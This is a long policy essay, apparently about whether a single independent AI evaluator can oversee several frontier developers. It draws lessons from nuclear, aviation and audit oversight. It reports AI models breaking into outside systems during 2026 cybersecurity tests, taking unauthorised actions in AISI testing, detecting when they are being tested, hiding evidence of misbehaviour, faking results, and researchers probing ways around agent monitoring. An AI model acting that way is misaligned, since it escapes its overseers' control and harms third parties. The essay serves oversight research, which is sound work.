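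Friendships are harder to handle because they change and people rarely announce them. Open Philanthropy, the funder that critics connect with METR, made grants in the same small community. Its grant investigators had to keep a list of family members, romantic partners, close friends, mentors and former employers who might cause a conflict, and update it every year. A shared overseer could keep such a list for each evaluator and each client. The list would work better if someone outside the field decided who should step aside. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. The reviewers would not need to understand AI to judge whether an evaluator was too close to a client.

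## Carrying safety lessons from one company to another

The main benefit claimed for sharing an overseer is that someone who finds a fault at one company can look for it at the others. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows what can happen when nobody does this. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised their mistake in time, and the reactor was at low power, so little harm resulted. The following February an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged colleagues to send clearer instructions to every plant with the same design. The company still hadn't sent them in March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another of its reactors. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted.

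### The steps and where they stall

Someone first has to notice the fault. This is hard at an AI developer because tests produce far more records than people can read, and a strange result may look like a glitch.

The overseer then has to remove whatever would identify the company. That is easy in an industry with hundreds of companies, but there are only a few frontier AI developers. Anyone who follows the news would recognize the developer from a warning that it had broken into a well-known platform. But if the overseer removes too much, the other developers receive advice such as "check your test environments", which they probably think they have already done.

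Getting the company's consent may take longest. A company that has just discovered its model inside someone else's systems will worry about lawsuits, and its lawyers will want it to say very little. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or harm to their competitive position. A standing rule avoids some of this reluctance because the companies agree to it before they know which of them will have an embarrassing incident to report.

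The warning must also reach someone who can use it. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote a memo, but it stayed inside the company. At an AI developer, a warning could easily go to a policy team that doesn't know how the test environments work.

Finally, somebody should confirm the repair. A company that replies that it looked and found nothing may not have looked very well.

### The incidents of summer 2026

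Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. OpenAI's models escaped one of the company's own test environments and broke into Hugging Face. In most of the other cases, the models were in an environment built by Irregular, a contractor that runs such tests for several developers. The developers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected.

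OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The first public sign came on 16 July, when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected. On 19 July OpenAI found evidence of the attack in its own systems. It contacted Hugging Face again the next day about some credentials it had found, and only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

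That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and by 24 July it had found three incidents in Irregular's environment. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular alerted OpenAI to a similar incident involving OpenAI's models, which OpenAI (2026) made public on 4 August. Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Irregular described Meta's case as the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed.

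Google took much longer. Irregular says it had notified all the relevant developers by the end of July, but Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The Wall Street Journal had already broken the story.

| Developer and test | Models entered outside systems | Developer learned of it | Developer told the public |
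|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own environment | 9–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, Irregular (three incidents) | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular | Date not published | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, Irregular | Date not published | By late July, according to Irregular | 5 August |
| Anthropic, Irregular (fourth incident) | January | August | 9 September |
| Google, Irregular | May | By late July, according to Irregular | 18 September |

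On 25 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a test in which it deliberately gave models internet access. It found 19 cases of models going beyond what it had authorised. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the other 17 involved another developer's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing.

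### What a shared overseer could have told the others

OpenAI told everyone what its models had done a day after it understood, so a shared overseer could hardly have spread the news faster. The longer delay was in noticing the problem. In January, a Claude model had entered an outside system from Irregular's environment. If someone had noticed then and Irregular had closed the connection, the later incidents at Anthropic and Google would probably not have happened, and perhaps not those at OpenAI and Meta either.

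An overseer might not have spotted the January incident. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, relied on an AI agent and missed it. Anthropic came across the incident in August while gathering records for METR, which was going to investigate the other three. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of an outside investigation helped uncover an incident before the outsiders had read anything, which is some evidence for having an overseer, though not for sharing one between companies.

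AISI's test is a better case for sharing. By Friday 24 July, Anthropic knew that models in these exercises could treat real systems as part of the game. AISI's test started the next day. That evening, an overseer working at Anthropic could have sent AISI a short message advising it to tell models exactly what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The message could have left out Anthropic's name and anything a competitor could use. AISI later identified the lack of such instructions as a possible cause of what happened. The warning might still have failed, since AISI's instructions already named several systems as off limits.

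Irregular was also an outsider shared by several developers, although it was a contractor rather than an overseer. Its mistake affected four developers, but a single repair covered all of them. Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (7 August 2026). If four separate contractors had made the same mistake, each would have needed its own repair.

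Irregular was much less useful to the public. When it published the findings of its investigation in August, it did not say how many incidents there had been. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". A contractor whose clients are the companies involved has little reason to disclose the full count. A shared overseer with the right to publish could have announced in early August that the fault had affected four developers, when the public knew of only three. It could also have tested the repaired environment itself instead of relying on Irregular's word that the fault was fixed.

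A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, which left them with different expectations. An overseer who saw several developers' contracts might have noticed that none made anyone responsible for checking the connection.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which handles every step of passing safety lessons from one company to another. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny had called on the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Every company that ran a nuclear power plant joined INPO.

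*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the standard study of how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works. INPO teams visit each plant roughly every two years, usually for about two weeks, to watch people work and interview them. The teams include engineers and operators on loan from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like and take good ideas back to their own plants. An AI equivalent would be an OpenAI engineer spending two weeks inspecting Anthropic's test environments, which neither company is likely to allow.

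INPO gives each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but the utilities' chief executives learn them at a private meeting, in front of their peers. Rees found that this embarrassed the heads of badly rated plants into action. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires members to belong to INPO and considers its assessments when setting premiums. METR, by contrast, avoided comparing companies in its spring exercise.

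Between visits, INPO collects reports of faults and accidents from all the plants, picks out the important ones and sends recommendations to every plant. On the next visit, inspectors check whether the plant has carried them out, which makes the recommendations much harder to ignore.

INPO's role at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how far this influence goes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but this had little effect on its owner, Philadelphia Electric, and INPO had no power to close it. INPO had more effect after the shutdown. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent the company a scathing letter saying that the failure extended to corporate management and that the company's reorganisation plan was inadequate.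 Soon afterwards, the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The plant restarted in 1989.

Safety at American plants improved in INPO's first decade. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and the utilities had their own reasons to avoid expensive shutdowns. The system also missed some problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The corrosion had been developing for years, through visits by both INPO and the NRC. Other plants had already found the kind of cracks that let the acid out, and the NRC had asked plants like Davis-Besse to inspect for them by the end of 2001.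 Despite this warning, the owner negotiated a delay of several weeks.

### Why the utilities helped one another

In 1979 most utilities had a local monopoly and charged prices set by a state regulator, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and a developer that helps a rival fix its test environment may also help that rival release a better model sooner.

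Monopoly may matter less than it seems, though. Since the late 1990s, many nuclear plants have sold their power in competitive markets, and INPO has survived. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), by the economist Catherine Hausman, found no evidence that safety got worse at the plants that switched. But every plant sells the same electricity, so safety advice gives away little about the product, whereas advice on training a safer AI model can also reveal how to train a better one.

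The utilities also suffered from each other's accidents. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for months, and public opposition hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

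AI developers have some of this shared fate. The incidents at four companies strengthened calls to slow down all of them. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no rival paid for the damage, and some of OpenAI's customers may have considered switching to Claude. Congress could copy the Price-Anderson rule and make every frontier developer contribute to the cost of a serious accident at any of them. Each would then have a financial reason to warn the others. This would be unfair to careful companies, as the Price-Anderson rule was to careful utilities.

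The third condition was the NRC, a regulator with the power to close plants. A utility that ignored INPO knew the NRC might intervene, and INPO usually didn't need to make that threat. Shared overseers of AI have no comparable regulator behind them in the US, and developers don't seem to be waiting for one. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could reproduce INPO's standards and perhaps its visits, but a company that did badly would have much less to fear.

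INPO has also been able to give the NRC its reports without making them public. A campaign group sued to obtain them, but in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) a federal appeals court ruled that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish. Secrecy made it easier for the utilities to be candid, but people living near a plant could not find out its rating. AI developers want similar clarity about disclosure. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum asked Congress for guidance on when information that companies volunteer to the government could become public.

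### Aviation's confidential reports

The aviation industry shares safety lessons without inspections like INPO's. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

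The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can write to its Aviation Safety Reporting System about anything that seemed dangerous. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details, add the report to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them. The FAA generally does not fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

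The system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a busy year. Its alerts have led airports to change confusing signs and chart-makers to correct charts, but NASA can't require anyone to act on them. Nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented, and counting reports doesn't help much, because the number may rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when people become more willing to report problems.

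An AI version would be most useful to employees. Someone at OpenAI who was nervous about talking to METR after the dismissals might write to a neutral office that promised to conceal their name. The office would find it harder to conceal the company, because there are so few developers. The protection from penalties would also need a regulator willing to waive them.

A reporting system only includes incidents that people notice. The United crew knew they had nearly hit the ground, but when Claude entered an outside system in January, nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew, so nobody could report it. An overseer who searches the records can find incidents that nobody noticed, and this will matter more as companies run more agents with fewer people watching them.

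### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers already have a channel for safety lessons in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. xAI and Nvidia, which both signed the White House Accord, are not members.

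The agreement lets members use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards, evaluations or incident response plans. This partly addresses the worry about commercial secrets, although it would be hard to prove that a company had used a tip to train a better product. Each member decides what to share.

In February, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. By May the Forum was crediting the exchanges with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example of a company changing something because of another's warning. The claim may well be true, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others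 and is easy to test. But the Forum is an industry body reporting on its own members, and outsiders can't check its claim.

All four developers involved in the summer's incidents were members. The agreement's categories mostly concern flaws in the models themselves and attacks on them, so a faulty test environment doesn't fit them well, although a member could have raised it voluntarily. The best-documented change came instead from OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic had stopped its tests and was searching its own records, and it publicly encouraged other developers to do the same. A private channel is still better for some lessons, such as a new jailbreak that criminals could copy, but much of what companies learned last summer was safe to publish.

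### What an overseer adds to incident reporting

Governments are now building systems for reporting AI incidents. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Later that month, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot so that lessons would not stay within one country or company (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

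Existing laws have large gaps. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. Lowering California's threshold would help, but it would not make up for the lack of an independent investigation, because a company's own account of an incident can be sincere and wrong. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September it had concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Developers who had read only the first account might have fixed their internet connections without changing how they trained their models.

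METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigator who has studied several incidents can more easily tell whether a fault is common or specific to one company. One METR researcher spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and published the results in March. METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses, and a team that knew about those at Anthropic could immediately check for them at OpenAI. METR has not shown that it found the OpenAI weaknesses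 this way.

A shared overseer therefore adds most by finding incidents that companies have missed and checking that the companies have fixed the problems. It adds less by sending warnings, because a reporting system can send them just as quickly and can also reach developers that have not hired the overseer. Spreading warnings only through a shared overseer would leave out smaller companies, academic laboratories and testers such as AISI, which may run the same models in worse environments.

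The overseer's contracts could include a standing rule for sharing warnings. If the overseer found a fault that let a model act outside its test environment, it would have 24 hours to warn all its clients and the public reporting body. The company where it found the fault could correct mistakes in the warning or ask to remove a commercial secret, but could not block its release. Companies that received the warning would have a week to report what they had checked, and the overseer would test a sample of their answers. If the name of the company with the fault leaked, its rivals might hesitate to exploit the news, since the same rule would apply to faults found in their own models.

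## Whether one overseer can cover several companies

A shared overseer can warn other clients about a fault only after finding it at one. Each client it takes on leaves less time to look for faults at the rest, so it needs enough staff and computing power to examine them all. Any weakness in its methods will affect its examination of every client.

### What an investigation costs

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) illustrates how much work a single incident can involve. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to make sense of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. At a minute per message, one person would have needed about 29 working weeks to read them all.

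The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 worth of credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood, called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI.

METR estimates that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost more than $10 million. The six-day investigation used about $67,000 of credits a day, which would total about $4 million over sixty days. The higher estimate must therefore include more intensive work or costs other than credits.

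Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI had spent 3 million GPU hours on its own investigation by early August (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). At a guessed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that is $6 million, or 15 times what METR's investigators used. The two figures measure different things, but OpenAI clearly had far more computing power to study the incident than the outsiders did.

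METR can afford more than it used to. METR's *Updates* announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had suggested that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Even so, $71 million would pay for at most seven rigorous inquiries, leaving nothing for salaries or research, and some of the commitments may cover several years. One inquiry at each of the four developers whose models entered outside systems this year would use more than half of the money.

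A shared overseer could save money by keeping one emergency team for all its clients, but that team may be too small if several clients have emergencies at once. In July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all learned of incidents within about two weeks, mostly because they had used the same contractor. METR's investigation at OpenAI also took longer than the planned two days, because the first data were too limited and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. If METR had promised the same three people to Anthropic that week, one of the companies would have had to wait.

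### Six people at each of six companies

METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research has six inside OpenAI. Putting a team of that size at each of the six signatories of the White House Accord would take 36 people. METR names at least 27 technical staff on its website.

| Companies covered | Evaluators needed | Left for other work, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 |
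| 4 | 24 | 3 |
| 6 | 36 | None (9 too few) |

Six people may be too many for Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, and too few for Google. But even with four clients, METR would have almost nobody left to develop new tests, and its existing ones would soon stop working on the latest models.

METR was short of time even before it had a team inside Anthropic. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from May that METR and other independent organisations felt "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development. They were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, to read and answer developers' safety claims, and to do all the assessments that companies and governments wanted. The new money should help, but METR can buy computing power much faster than it can find and train evaluators.

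Occasional assessments need fewer people than permanent teams. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating took the equivalent of two and a half people for just over eleven weeks. Running a study of that size at each of the six companies every three months would take a little under half the working time of 27 people. METR could probably manage this, but it would learn about many decisions only after the companies had made them.

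Another way to save time is to do less at each company. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review of Anthropic's misalignment risks as "relatively lightweight". A review of this kind works well for checking whether a company's argument makes sense, but it can't reveal a problem the company has missed. A shared overseer under pressure could easily do six such reviews and present them as full coverage. Every published review should therefore state how many people worked on it and for how long.

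METR's attention is also uneven. Its list of updates for 2026 includes eight single-company assessments, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in the joint exercise in the spring but have no individual assessments on the list. Anthropic gets the most assessments partly because it publishes long Risk Reports and invites METR to review them. But this would be a poor way for a shared overseer to divide its time, because the company that invites the most scrutiny is probably not the one that needs it most.

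### Whether auditors can keep pace

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, wants audit teams to match development teams role for role. He told Krywko that a role missing from the audit team "can't be audited". He also thinks that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. By this standard, six evaluators cannot audit a company with thousands of employees.

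Chiodo's standard seems too strict for an evaluator with a narrower task. An evaluator checking whether a company's agents can escape its monitoring doesn't need a counterpart for every engineer who makes training cheaper. In March, one METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. But the standard is a useful warning against broad conclusions. For example, a team without a security specialist shouldn't say that a company's models are safe from theft.

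The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. Hiring more people to run the same tests would not remove those limits. AI can help evaluators keep up, as it did with the 70,000 messages, but then the quality of the investigation depends on how well the model reads the material.

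Few organisations can do this work, but the number is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic use six between them, and Anthropic is in early discussions with several others. Mowshowitz considers all four of OpenAI's partners good choices. But the six aren't interchangeable. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, couldn't take over Goodfire's work, for example, and only METR knows both companies.

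### Errors of chance and errors of method

Suppose three companies have the same flaw in how they monitor their agents, and an overseer who examines any one of them has a 20% chance of missing it. This is realistic. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discussed industry-wide patterns in the risks from AI agents, and this year one faulty test environment affected four developers.

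An overseer who has time to read only a sample of the agents' records might miss the flaw by chance, because none of the sampled records happen to show it. The overseer draws a new sample at the next company and may well find the flaw there. If the chance of a miss is 20% at each company and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the flaw at all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

The fault might instead lie in the evaluator's method. If the models can tell when they are being tested and behave well until the test ends, the evaluator will find nothing wrong at any of the companies, even after repeating the test many times. If there is a 20% chance that the method cannot detect this flaw, there is a 20% chance that all three companies keep it.

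| | Misses due to chance | Misses due to one shared method |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw unseen at all three companies | 0.8% | 20% |
| Flaw unseen at one or more companies | 48.8% | 20% |
| Average number of companies with an unseen flaw | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same average, if one discovery leads to a successful check of the others | 0.024 | 0.6 |

Each company has a 20% chance of keeping the flaw, so before anyone shares a discovery, the average number of companies that keep it is 0.6 (3 × 0.2), whether the misses come from chance or from an error of method. An error of method only makes the misses happen together. When the misses are due to chance, someone nearly always finds the flaw at one or more of the companies and can tell the others where to look. The flaw then survives only if the overseer misses it at all three, so the average falls to 0.024 (3 × 0.008). When the method can't detect the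 flaw, there is no discovery to share, and the average stays at 0.6.

The last row assumes that a company always finds the flaw once it knows what to look for. If it succeeds only 80% of the time, the average in the first column rises from 0.024 to about 0.14, which is still less than a quarter of 0.6.

The second row shows how often at least one company still has the flaw, which matters because some flaws could cause a catastrophe even if only one company had them. Three overseers who use different methods and never talk to each other leave the flaw in at least one company in almost half of cases, compared with 20% for a single overseer using one method. Separate overseers are much safer only if they tell each other what they find.

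In practice, some misses will come from bad luck and others from limits in the method. Suppose an examination misses the flaw in 20% of cases, 5 percentage points because the method can't detect it and 15 because of bad luck. The flaw then goes unnoticed at every company in about 5.4% of cases, nearly seven times as often as it would if every miss were due to bad luck. Examining more companies hardly helps, because the figure can't fall below 5%.

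Errors of method are probably common in AI evaluation. In a November study in METR's *Notes*, which covered 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because they noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap. In August, Transluce reported that models also adapt to the person they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that researchers don't really know how to solve this.

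An evaluator's AI assistants can have blind spots too. If GPT-5.6 Sol tends to overlook a certain kind of deception, an overseer who uses it to read every client's records will miss that deception at every company. When METR's report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a commenter warned that its method "would fail catastrophically" in a more serious case. That may be too harsh, but an agent that hides its plans from human readers may also hide them from an AI reader. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

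A good test for one company's models often works on another's. In 2025 METR repeated a Google DeepMind study of monitoring and found evidence that the technique also worked on other companies' models. An overseer can therefore develop a test once and use it at six companies, which is much of why sharing saves money. But using the same test everywhere, the cheapest way to run a shared overseer, also carries the greatest risk of missing the same problem at every company.

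### Theft and collapse

A single theft from a shared overseer can expose several companies' secrets, though sharing doesn't necessarily make thefts more frequent, since one large overseer can afford better security than three small ones. An attack can also interrupt work even if the hackers steal nothing. When hackers targeted METR in May, METR cut off its staff's access to sensitive data until it understood the scope of the attack. The same sensible precaution at a shared overseer could halt confidential work on every client at once.

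The overseer might also fail. When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients could turn to four other large accounting firms. If six AI developers lost their only overseer, they might find no replacement that knew their models. A new overseer would need time to learn how each company works.

Even without a scandal, companies could lose a shared overseer if its donors lost interest or a client bought it. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. If Goodfire had also been working for a rival and had accepted, that rival would have lost its overseer, and people who knew its secrets would have been working for OpenAI. Nobody can buy a non-profit such as METR in quite the same way, but a developer could hire its best evaluators one by one. Contracts could reduce the damage by letting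 a client end the work and have its data deleted if a competitor buys the overseer.

### Two overseers or several methods

One remedy is to have two overseers examine each company. If each uses a different method that has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, and those chances are independent, both will miss it in 4% of cases. But evaluators read the same research and use the same AI models to search records, so they may miss the same things. If the second method fails half the time when the first one does, both will miss the flaw in 10% of cases. That is still half the risk with one overseer, but a second overseer helps much more if its people think differently from the first's.

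Getting independent judgments from two overseers may be difficult. When METR tested OpenAI's monitoring, it paired one of its employees with one from Redwood Research. They brought ideas from two organisations but worked together, so neither gave a separate verdict. Greenblatt, who was at Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, now appears on METR's staff list. In such a small field, two overseers can become more alike as people move between them.

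OpenAI could try a better version without hiring anyone else. Apollo's study of subversion overlaps with METR's search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run. OpenAI could give both the same part of that run and ask for separate conclusions. If they disagreed, OpenAI would learn that at least one method had missed something or raised a false alarm.

The other remedy is for a single overseer to rotate its methods. It could read training records at the first company, set traps for the models at the second and study how staff use the models at the third, then swap a few months later. If the three methods have unrelated blind spots, the flaw goes undetected at all three companies in only 0.8% of cases, and the overseer needs no more evaluators than before. When the overseer finds something with one method, it can immediately use that method at the other companies. Cotra worries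 about companies training their models to pass tests, and rotation makes this harder because a company won't know which test comes next.

Chiodo wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't help anyone anticipate problems that haven't happened yet. Each is right about the weakness of the other's approach, so an overseer should alternate between setting traps and sampling ordinary use.

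Rotating tests makes companies harder to compare, since a worse result may only mean a stricter test. The overseer could keep a few tests the same everywhere to allow comparison. A more serious limit is that the same people devise all the methods. They can't design a test for a kind of behaviour that none of them has imagined, but a second organisation might think of it.

The two remedies work well together. If two organisations divided the six companies between them, each could place six people at each of three companies and send two people to each of the other three to check the other organisation's work. Each would then need 24 evaluators, slightly fewer than METR's 27 technical staff. The second organisation would have to grow to about METR's size, and both would need more people to keep inventing tests. But if one of them collapsed, the other would already have people inside all six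 companies.

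## Who checks the overseer

A careless overseer hired by one developer mostly endangers that developer's users. If six developers share that overseer, the standard of oversight drops at all six, and outsiders will struggle to notice because they see only the published part of each report. In accounting, one firm's weaknesses can reach nearly all its clients. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that US inspectors examined 29 audits by the accounting firm BDO USA in 2023 and found serious gaps in 25 of them. Investors could not have learned this from the audit opinions, which use much the same wording whether the work behind them is good or bad. They know because a regulator inspects the auditors, whereas evaluators of frontier AI have no such regulator.

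### How US law supervises auditors

Until 2002, large American accounting firms mostly checked each other. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's methods in 2001 and passed them, and Andersen announced the result in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt. That July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that the SEC oversees. Public companies and brokerages fund it through a compulsory fee, so its budget doesn't depend on the firms it inspects.

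A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company. Registration is weak evidence of competence. caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports that 863 of the 1,444 registered firms perform none of the audits that require registration. The register gives the PCAOB a list of firms to inspect, and the PCAOB can revoke a firm's registration.

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones, and read the working papers, which the firm has to keep for seven years. The PCAOB then publishes a report, but it withholds its criticisms of the firm's internal quality controls for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. The PCAOB (2026) announced two such cases on 1 September. The threat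 of publication gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, and an AI supervisor could use the same rule with a much shorter deadline, since a developer can release several models in a year.

Sarbanes-Oxley also bars auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, such as keeping their books, designing their financial systems or running their internal audits. SEC rules forbid most business partnerships between auditor and client. Similar rules would bar Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while running a joint business group with it, and Goodfire from assessing monitoring that it helped OpenAI build. The lead partner on an audit must step down after five years, though this seems to help mainly around the time of the change.

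The PCAOB can fine firms, bar individuals from the profession and cancel a firm's registration. Its largest fine so far, in 2024, was $25 million for KPMG's Dutch firm, where hundreds of staff had cheated on training tests. Cancellation is a realistic threat for a small firm but much less so for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), because their clients make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market and would have few other auditors to choose from. A supervisor of AI overseers would have the same difficulty if all six signatories of the White House Accord shared one overseer. Closing it would leave all six companies unexamined, so the supervisor would need milder sanctions, such as removing the people responsible, and a second overseer able to take over.

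The inspection timetable would also need changing. The PCAOB visits firms with few clients every three years, and an overseer of six companies would fall into that group. An AI supervisor should visit the overseer every year and, with only six clients to cover, could review its work at all of them.

### The latest inspection results

A deficient audit, in the table below, is one in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still have been correct. Ho and Flook give these rates for the six largest firms:

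| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Inspectors mainly choose risky audits, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

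CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests instead that the regulator has become more lenient. Its author puts the odds of such a large improvement happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the previous year's improvement but published none for this one. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The author suspects that some firms persuaded the PCAOB or the SEC to remove findings, but admits this is speculation.

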